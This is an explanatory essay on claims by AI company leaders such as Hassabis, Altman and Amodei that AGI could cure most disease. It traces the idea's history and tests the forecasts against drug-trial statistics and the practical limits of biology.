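# The promise that AGI will cure disease and speed up science, and how it draws people into AI work

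## What is being promised, and where did the promise come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Leaders of the largest AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, say that such systems could end most disease, solve the world's energy problems and fit a century of science into a decade. They say this to the public, to investors and to the people they hope to hire. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time few people outside small circles of mathematicians, science fiction readers and futurists took it seriously.

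There is no agreed test for AGI, and the definitions differ in a way that matters for medicine. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, requires a system to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. A system could do most paid office work and still be unable to form a new hypothesis, an ability Hassabis found missing from AI in April 2025. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the standard definition of superintelligence in 1998, which requires a system to outperform the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity.

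### The promise in its recent forms

Hassabis has made the boldest statement about disease. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In April 2025 an interviewer on the American TV programme 60 Minutes asked him whether AI could end all disease. "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so," he answered, according to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), adding that he didn't see why not. He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut that to months or even weeks. He acknowledged that this sounds incredible, but said people used to think the same about working out protein structures. He also put AGI five to ten years away, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according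 to a tech visionary*. The two forecasts leave at most about five years between the arrival of AGI and the end of disease, and possibly none.

A year later, Hassabis was using grander language and no longer gave a deadline of a decade. On 19 May 2026 he closed the main presentation at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, by saying that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Bonifield (2026), in *Demis Hassabis said this might be the ‘foothills of the singularity.’*, reported that he had just introduced a set of research tools and spoken of reinventing drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease". Bonifield noted that Hassabis had told Bloomberg a few months earlier that the singularity was another word for the arrival of full AGI and that "we're nowhere near that". Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind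 founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that his team had debated the line and that he wanted to be authentic about his thinking. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he conceded that such terms were "a little bit provocative". He wanted governments and economists to prepare, and he expected AGI around 2030, perhaps in 2029.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He told staff that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug discovery company he also runs (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

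In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" AI could figure out how to cure cancer. Compute means computing capacity, which companies now measure by the power it draws. The headline of Roytburg (2025), *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York*, compares the power needed for OpenAI's plans at the time to that used by two large cities. Altman did not derive the 10 gigawatts from anything about cancer. In the next sentence he assigned the same amount to tutoring every student on earth, and argued that a shortage of computing would force a choice between the two. He was using cancer as an example in an argument for building data centres, and did not explain how a running data centre would lead to a recovered patient. In another conditional statement three months earlier, he raised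 the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the reasoning at much greater length in a 2024 essay.

### Three claims that travel together

Statements like these mix three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest promise is that narrow AI tools, which do one kind of task, help scientists work faster, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. AlphaFold is the usual example. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes another, newer Google software that summarises literature and runs genomic analyses in minutes rather than hours.

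A larger claim is that AGI will do the work of scientists, from choosing the problem and designing the experiment to reading the result and deciding what to try next. If it holds, a company can add researchers by adding computers, and the number of scientists no longer depends on how many people are trained.

The largest claim is that superintelligence would solve the problems outright. On this view, a mind far better than ours would find cures that no number of human researchers would find soon enough to be useful.

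Success with tools is only weak evidence for the rest of the promise. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis explained why protein folding had suited AI. The problem had a clear objective, and fifty years of laboratory work had produced a public database of about 150,000 known structures to learn from. He said even that was very little data for machine learning. Nobody has a comparable set of right answers for curing Alzheimer's disease, and a program can't score its own attempts at a cure the way it can score a predicted structure.

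Hassabis treats the tools and AGI as separable. He said at Stanford that, if he could have waved a magic wand, scientists would have built AGI slowly in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, perhaps ten years later than it will now arrive. In the meantime, they would have used parts of the technology to build specialised systems, "more AlphaFolds", and applied those to disease. By his account, much of the medical benefit does not have to wait for AGI. Isomorphic Labs takes a similar approach, building specialised models for drug design, but its stated ambition varies. Hassabis told Albergotti that the aim was a technology to cure "hundreds of diseases". A week before that interview, Isomorphic Labs (2026) quoted him in a press release on "our mission to solve all disease". The second aim is far larger, since rare diseases alone number in the thousands.

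### How a drug reaches patients

Most of the promise concerns medicine, much of which reaches people as drugs. A drug project normally starts with a target, which is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose behaviour researchers believe drives the disease. Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target and alter it until it is potent enough, has little effect on other molecules and survives in the body long enough to work. Researchers then run preclinical tests in cells and animals. Moretta (2026) writes in *Pharmaceutical Drug Lifecycle* that about 95% of candidates are lost before any human trial, and that getting a drug from discovery to market takes 10 to 15 years.

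Tests in people follow, usually in the three phases described in *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of early drug testing. Phase 1 checks safety, generally by giving rising doses to a small number of healthy volunteers, though cancer trials mostly enrol patients instead. Phase 2 tests the drug in a modest number of people with the disease, to look for signs that it works and to settle the dose. Phase 3 tests the chosen dose in a much larger group. The company then files its data with a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the company may sell the drug.

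The pass rates below come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an analysis of trial outcomes from 2014 to 2023. The durations are averages for 2011 to 2020 from an earlier study by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, and its partners. The last column shows the pass rates multiplied together.

| Stage | Main question | Average length | Share that passes | Left of 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1 |
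|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | Are there signs that it works? | 3.6 years | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large group? | 3.3 years | 55% | 72 |
| Regulatory review | Do benefits outweigh risks? | 1.3 years | 92% | 67 |

About 6.7% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The pass rate is lowest in Phase 2, where many drugs turn out not to help patients. The overall rate used to be higher. Chancellor (2024) traces the industry's familiar 10% benchmark to a 2014 article that put the rate at 10.4%. Norstella attributes the fall partly to harder diseases and partly to crowding, where companies drop many drugs because a rival is ahead, regardless of the biology. Biological markers also contribute to the fall, because they now allow companies to abandon a weak drug before paying for a large trial.

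The method of counting also matters. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) compared the number of compounds entering Phase 1 at large firms with the number of approvals, and found an average success rate of about 14%, with individual firms between 8% and 23%. Anyone who says that AI has raised success rates has to say which baseline they mean, because a 12% success rate is above the lowest firm's rate but below the average.

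Trials are not getting faster either. The median time from first human dose to approval reached ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the idle gaps between trials grew by three months.

Hassabis's answer on 60 Minutes looks odd given these numbers. The ten years he gave for designing a drug is about how long human trials alone now take, after the design is finished. Even a perfect molecule that entered its first trial on the day of the broadcast would, at the median pace, reach pharmacies in 2035, when his decade ends. For all disease to be gone by then, trials would have to become several times faster, or most of the cures would have had to be in testing already. More charitably, he may have meant that the means of ending disease would exist by then,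 with the cures still on their way to patients, which the phrase "within reach" allows.

### From the last invention to a business plan

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out that condition when they quote him.

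Good's argument is weakest where it moves from machine design to everything else. His loop works if progress comes from thought alone, or nearly so. A machine might be able to design a better machine with only thought and a factory, but a cure has to be tested in a body, which takes as long as the body takes to respond. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a private note from 1998, which the writer James Barrat later published, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

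Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, gave the idea its present name, the singularity. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He chose the name because he thought our existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond that point. The paper is gloomy. Its subtitle is about how to survive, and Vinge lists human extinction among the possible outcomes. Hassabis uses the word for the era that AGI brings in, and he still means a break in history, but without most of Vinge's dread.

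The hopeful version came from the transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. During the 1990s they gathered on mailing lists and in small organisations such as Max More's Extropy Institute, where they discussed freezing the dead for later revival, indefinite lifespans and uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these hopes to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Medicine is a large part of the book, which describes microscopic robots repairing the body from inside the bloodstream, but Kurzweil saw curing disease as a step towards leaving biology behind.

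In 1996, aged 17, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an online essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, declaring that he had had it with disease, old age, world hunger and a death rate of 150,000 people a day. "We can end this," he wrote, by reaching superintelligence as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help bring that about. At the time, he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it.

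Within a few years he had given up that assumption. He came to think that intelligence makes a system better at reaching its goals but doesn't make those goals good, so somebody would have to get the goals right beforehand, and nobody knew how. In autobiographical essays of 2008, he described his earlier plan as a mistake that could have destroyed the world. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for stopping the race to superintelligence. He never stopped believing that a superintelligence could cure disease, but the power that made him want to hurry at 17 later frightened him.

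The companies grew partly out of this world. Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman. That year Hassabis and Legg went to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Their business plan was to solve intelligence, then "use it to solve everything else", by which Hassabis meant science and medicine in particular. The few British venture capitalists they approached were "quite confused", Hassabis recalled at Stanford, "but we really meant it". Google DeepMind still says on its website that it is "committed to solving intelligence, to advance science".

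OpenAI was founded out of worry as much as hope. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and in May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Their non-profit opened that December, aiming to advance AI in the way most likely to "benefit humanity as a whole" without needing to make money. The founders wrote that it was equally hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society and how much it could damage it. They didn't name any diseases they hoped to cure. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

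Since then, the hope has attracted much more money. DeepMind began with a couple of million dollars. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in a single round in May 2026, from backers including Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund. When OpenAI reorganised itself in 2025, the foundation that controls it made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health, curing disease and protection against AI's risks. OpenAI is no longer free from the need to make a financial return. Its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes the abundance that cheap AI should bring as part of the mission and also as the "economic engine that drives our business".

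The companies now rarely mention uploaded minds in public and talk about medicine instead. The change is understandable, since few people want to live inside a computer and almost everyone has lost somebody to cancer. Some of the older vision survives later in the same speeches. At Stanford, Hassabis also talked about travelling to the stars and using the resources of the solar system within 10 to 30 years. But when he turned to the public's distrust of AI, he went back to health. He said there ought to be twenty AlphaFolds by now, and that the field had to stop talking about curing cancer hypothetically and "actually cure cancer".

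## How would more intelligence turn into cures?

The fullest argument that AI could cure most disease comes from Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he ran Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that AI would give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He was describing a world in which everything goes right, and he called his forecasts guesses. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described the earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the dangers of AI.

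The 5 to 10 years begin with the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI. He prefers that term to AGI, which he finds imprecise and too close to science fiction. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can do anything a person working remotely can do, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The company that trained it could run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer.

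### Where thinking helps and where it doesn't

Amodei doesn't think such a system would transform the world within days, because somebody still has to build the hardware and run the experiments. He also rejects the view that it would add very little. To find a position between the two, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when only the thinking improves, depend on what else the task needs. He lists five things that could run short:

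- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each builds on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much until someone builds a bigger accelerator.
- Intrinsic complexity. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely buys only about ten more days of forecast.
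- Constraints from humans. Laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments are all slow to change.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

In biology, Amodei expects slow experiments, poor data and complexity to limit progress most, with human constraints mattering later, in clinical trials. Some early replies accepted his list of limits but thought they were tighter than he did. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, put more weight on slow experiments and poor data, while Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* gave more weight to institutions and law.

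Amodei doesn't think any of these limits are permanent, except physical law. AI might invent a cell test that replaces months of animal work, design an instrument that collects the missing data, or help improve the trial system. He therefore expects the limits to restrict progress heavily at first and less over time. His forecast depends on how quickly this happens, and he has little to go on beyond his experience as a biologist.

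### A virtual biologist

Amodei describes a "virtual biologist", an AI that does nearly everything human biologists do. It would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or tell people which ones to run, and invent new ways of measuring things. He compares it to a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory and directs its graduate students. Many biologists doubt that AI will change their field much. They say it can analyse data but can't produce better data. Amodei thinks they have the wrong kind of machine in mind. He treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though it is a narrow tool in a narrow field.

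The economist Jones (2025) calculated in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that, to speed up research tenfold in a typical field, AI would have to take over about half of the research tasks people do now. This holds no matter how well AI does those tasks.

Anthropic now runs biological experiments in its own laboratory and wants AI agents to work with the equipment while people stay involved, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Built Its Reputation On AI Software* (2026). The company is staying out of clinical trials.

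### Ten times the discoveries

Amodei bases his argument on an estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools or methods for measuring or changing living things precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, mRNA vaccines, and CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Another is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogramme them to attack cancer. If such discoveries came ten times as often, a decade would produce about a hundred, as many as human scientists would otherwise make in a century. Amodei thinks most other progress would follow from these.

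He has several reasons for thinking that more ability would raise the rate:

- A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and he takes that as a sign of skill rather than luck.
- Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier.
- Successful projects are often small and improvised, so money doesn't seem to be what was missing.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

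In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar figure for technology in general, arguing that AI able to do the work of human researchers would bring a century of progress in a decade.

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a late discovery. He says biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The history supports him only in part. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2005 several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see only because public databases by then held far more viral DNA. Experiments on yogurt bacteria confirmed in 2007 that the system works as a form of immunity, and in 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues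 showed that they could programme it to cut DNA at a chosen place. For much of the 25 years, biologists lacked data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself lists. Cleverer scientists might have saved several of the years after 2005. Publication caused some of the earlier delay, because Francisco Mojica had found the match with viruses by 2003 but spent about two years getting journals to publish it.

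Hindsight also makes the argument look stronger than it is. We pick out the 1987 observation because we know where it led. Biologists at the time had many unexplained sequences to study, and most would have revealed very little even after years of work. Estimating the returns to intelligence would require counting the equally promising leads that failed, which Amodei doesn't do. Millions of AI copies could follow far more leads than people can, but each lead still needs experiments.

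The repeated success of a few scientists is also ambiguous, because it could come from skill or from the money, equipment and good students that earlier success attracts. Amodei's point about small, improvised projects is a reasonable answer, though he bases it on impressions rather than a survey.

Even if the discoveries came ten times as often, medicine might not move ten times as fast. Suppose they account for half of all progress and the rest continues at its usual pace. If the two halves add together, the total speed-up is 5.5 times (half of ten, plus a half), and ten years would bring 55 years of progress, which only just reaches the bottom of Amodei's range. The speed-up is much smaller if the work happens in sequence, with half the time spent on discovery and half on turning the discovery into a treatment. A process that used to take 20 years would then take 11, a speed-up of 1.8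 times.

Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that the rest "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. It does, but slowly. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023, eleven years after the 2012 result. One of its targets, sickle cell disease, was an unusually easy case because scientists had known since 1949 that a faulty haemoglobin molecule causes it. For the compressed century to happen, AI has to shorten that eleven-year delay as well as the search for the next discovery like CRISPR.

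### Why not a hundred times?

Amodei asks why AI shouldn't speed up discovery a hundredfold. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would mean going at least 100 times faster than usual, but the first allows more calendar time.

Latency is how long a single project takes from start to finish, and throughput is how many projects succeed per year. Extra copies of an AI raise throughput because they can work side by side. They reduce latency much less, because they don't make an individual experiment run faster, and scientists need some minimum number of experiments in sequence to learn what they can't work out by logic alone. If a discovery needs four successive rounds of animal experiments lasting six months each, it takes at least two years. A thousand teams could pursue a thousand such discoveries at once,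 but none would finish sooner than that. Ten years would allow five generations of discoveries, each building on the one before.

AI could also cut the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, as Amodei says in a footnote, so his tenfold figure is not a ceiling derived from his five limits. He writes "at least" ten, and his reasoning would support a figure of 5 or 50 nearly as well.

### Would trials get shorter?

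Human trials are the obvious difficulty, since they often take years. Amodei blames part of the delay on bureaucracy, but he thinks much of it happens because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to tell a small benefit from chance.

Statistically, he is right about the size of trials. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, each group needs about 16/*d*² patients to meet the usual standards of proof, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the typical spread of results between patients. A drug with a small effect (*d* = 0.2) needs about 400 patients per group, while one with a large effect (*d* = 0.8) needs about 25.

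He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as an example of speed, saying regulators approved them in nine months and arguably should have needed about two. If each drug is delayed by around a year, many drugs are tested at once and each needs only a few attempts, he thinks radical change within 5 to 10 years is quite possible.

The speed of the Covid-19 vaccine trials is a limited guide to how quickly other drugs could be tested. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial enrolled more than 40,000 people even though the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, because only a small share of the volunteers caught the virus in any given month. The trial finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast. Governments had also ordered doses in advance, and regulators granted emergency authorisation in December 2020, before the first vaccine received full American approval in August 2021. A drug to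 prevent Alzheimer's would have none of these advantages. However well it worked, researchers would have to wait for people in the untreated group to fall ill, unless they had an early biological sign that reliably predicted the disease.

Amodei later put more stress on the obstacle in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He repeated that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials, but wrote that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline and warned that without reform AI would "jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting computer predictions of toxicity and dose. He also wants more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. By his account, the speed of the compressed century depends on regulatory changes as well as on science.

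### The forecasts, and a check on two of them

Amodei also lists what he expects for particular diseases. He says the list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

| Area | Forecast for 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | What he expects to be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains; reaching poor countries |
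| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention by embryo screening; cures for most people already affected | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Damage already done |
| Heart disease, diabetes and others | Better treatment | No particular exception |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions | Conditions tied to the structure of the brain |
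| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Knowing within the decade that it has happened |

He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades, and that human science is therefore on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the share of the original death rate left after *n* years is 0.98 to the power *n*. The death rate would be down by 64% after 50 years and by 87% after 100. A 95% fall would take about 148 years.

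A compressed century would therefore remove most cancer deaths, as Amodei says, but it would not reach 95% on this trend. To get there in 5 to 10 years, AI would have to make the decline 15 to 30 times faster. The 2% is also too high for the United States, where the death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, or roughly 1.3% a year. At that pace, a 95% fall would take more than 200 years. Much of the decline came from people giving up smoking, which a virtual biologist can't make them do. The trend also covers only deaths, while Amodei expects new cases to fall by 95% too. A new method could break the trend, and he is especially hopeful about drugs that would destroy tumours at their very beginning, but his 95% would then depend on drugs that nobody has invented yet.

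The lifespan forecast relies even more on a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so Amodei considers another doubling "on trend". He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different problem, but he still expects science to continue the trend. Once most children survive, however, preventing childhood deaths can add little more to life expectancy, and the longest human life on record is 122 years. He offers some direct evidence, chiefly drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. The same gain in people would be remarkable but still well short of a doubling.

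He has less evidence about mental illness, and he notes that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He guesses that human scientists would cure or prevent most of it within a hundred years on their own, then applies the same compression.

### How the forecast has changed

Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Amodei restated the forecast in September 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular system that may offer a new way to edit genes. He said that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years was possible if AI could contribute at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). The discovery is the kind his theory of progress predicts, but it is at an early stage, comparable to the beginning of CRISPR's development, and people still have to turn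 the system into a tool and then use that tool to develop a treatment.

By November he sounded more certain. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." Reece's *Disease relics* (2026) quoted the line from a clip then circulating. Amodei gave the same forecast in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that his 2024 timeline had depended on powerful AI arriving, and that he had set different goals for the four conditions. He had promised only better treatment for heart disease.

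The dates have also become tighter. In June 2026 Amodei expected powerful AI if current trends held for another year or two, or roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028. Adding his 5 to 10 years gives a range from 2032 to 2038, while "less than a decade" from November 2026 runs out in late 2036. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article that calls the new deadline impossible because a drug typically spends seven years in human testing. That is close to Amodei's own figure. At that pace, a cure would have to enter its first human trial by late 2029, about two years after powerful AI arrives on his schedule. "Impossible" is too strong if trials can shorten as much as Amodei hopes, but otherwise the deadline leaves almost no time to discover anything.

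In August, Dario Amodei conceded that AI companies, including Anthropic, had yet to deliver, and he called this the fairest complaint against them, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026).

### Is he too cautious?

Some readers of Amodei's 2024 essay, mostly people who expect AI to change the world faster than he does, complained that he was too timid. He imagines millions of AIs somewhat smarter than the best humans, then in effect leaves them at that level for 5 to 10 years, and his critics see no reason for progress to stop there. They argue that powerful AI could design better AI and better chips, and help produce more energy to run them, so there would soon be far more AIs, and much more capable ones. Capable robots might also speed up experiments tenfold by taking over the manual work. The critics agree with Amodei that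 new tools get around the limits of data and complexity, and they ask why a much more capable system wouldn't invent tools to get around whatever limits remain.

Amodei had answered part of this in footnote 10 of the essay. He thinks powerful AI will probably build more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than people imagine, because other factors will come to limit progress and each further gain in intelligence will then achieve less. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and argues that intelligence itself has an upper bound. In posts quoted by the blog Noahpinion, he compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which stops being worthwhile once the ball is nearly a sphere.

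In the footnote, Amodei raises the right question but doesn't answer it. His case for a tenfold speed-up depends on limits that allow that much but not far more, and he has no independent measure of how tight those limits are. He may also have another reason for stopping at tenfold. In another footnote, he writes that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence, and that "tame is good". That is a view about what pace is desirable, so it doesn't help predict how fast AI could change things.

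In medicine, the two sides differ most over prediction. If a far more capable AI could forecast a drug's effects in the human body so reliably that regulators accepted the forecast in place of most of the trial, the longest delay in the process would shrink. Amodei's tenfold estimate might well be too low in that case. Nobody has built such a model. Scientists would need large amounts of good data from human bodies to build one, and they could collect much of it only as fast as people fall ill and recover.

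## What could hold back even a superintelligence?

Amodei expects a clever enough AI to gradually overcome most of the limits on biology. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who has run clinical trials and co-founded start-ups, disagrees. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that medicine already has more brilliant scientists than it can use, and that it lacks good data, workable rules and the right incentives. She directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so she, like Amodei, has a side in this argument.

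Her evidence is mostly historical. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, yet she sees little effect on cancer deaths or drug approvals. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was 20% around 2011, when her father had it, and 21.9% fourteen years later.

New drugs have become more expensive to develop even as computers have become faster. As the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo explains in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, the biotechnologist Jack Scannell showed in 2012 that the cost of bringing a new drug to market, after inflation, had doubled about every nine years since the 1950s, which amounts to about a hundredfold increase over sixty years. He named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law backwards. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* follows Teslo in attributing the increase more to trials than to discovery.

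The record is less bleak than Javorsky makes it. The American cancer death rate has been falling since the early 1990s, and the FDA approved roughly twice as many new drugs a year in the decade to 2024 as it did in the 2000s. The growth of medical knowledge is also a poor measure of intelligence, because much of it is just more papers. Amodei's argument depends on a few exceptional scientists, and we can't infer much from a glut of ordinary research about what millions of exceptional minds would do. Still, Javorsky's history is evidence against the view that more research brings proportionally more cures. To know whether better thinking would help, we have to look at the obstacles.

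### Biology has no rulebook

A computer can play chess well because it has the rules and can calculate what follows from them. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky said that an AI has no such rules to start from in biology. She disagrees with the common argument that a large enough computer could simulate a body because bodies obey the laws of physics. She said that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with processors covering the whole Earth.

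A rough calculation supports her. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating a week takes about 6 × 10²⁰ steps. Even with only one operation per atom per step, that requires about 4 × 10⁴⁸ operations. Ten processors on every square metre of the planet, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 26 billion years, nearly twice the age of the universe.

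A shortcut might make it unnecessary to model a body molecule by molecule. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather using equations for air in bulk. But an August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that biologists have no such equations for bodies and can't even list everything a body contains. McCarty gives some examples of what biologists don't know. If they move a gene from a small flowering plant into the bacterium *E. coli*, they can't predict whether the cell will make a working protein. They have to test it. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes still have no known function. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, from mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

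AlphaFold managed without a rulebook because it had plenty of solved examples to learn from, and a way to check its answers. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who expects AI to change the world a great deal, doubts that cancer research is similar. In her view, language models are good at tasks whose results people can verify, and curing cancer is full of tasks where they can't, according to Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*

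### The measurements are missing

If an AI can't calculate the answers, it has to learn them from measurements, and many of those don't exist. Transformer gives the example of a tumour that has stopped responding to a drug. A doctor can remove a sample, but it shows only some of the tumour's cells at a single moment. Researchers usually have to destroy a cell to find out what is in it, so they can't watch that cell become resistant. They can watch cells grow in a dish, but a dish has no immune system or blood supply.

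Better tools are easing this limit. McCarty describes Live-seq, a method that draws as little as a trillionth of a litre of fluid from a cell and reads the RNA in it without killing the cell. A group at Caltech engineered cells to package and release their own RNA, so researchers can follow changes as they happen. People invented both methods without powerful AI, which supports Amodei's expectation that clever scientists will get around a shortage of data by inventing instruments. But cells in a laboratory are much easier to reach than cells deep inside a patient.

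### Slow cells and clumsy robots

*E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under ideal conditions, and human cells about once a day. Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. McCarty thinks scientists could save a day or two by switching to faster-growing organisms, such as a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes.

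No substitute for a patient gives faster results, and chronic diseases, as Javorsky notes, take decades to unfold. The problem is extreme for Jacob Kimmel, who runs NewLimit, a company trying to extend lifespan. He told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

Robots could do laboratory work around the clock, and they already handle some simpler tasks. Kimmel says they still struggle with biology because factory robots repeat a fixed set of movements, while an experimenter makes many small decisions based on faint signals. He thinks superintelligence combined with better hardware would make self-running laboratories more realistic. Transformer estimates that it will take years, if not decades, before robots can handle a wriggling mouse pup.

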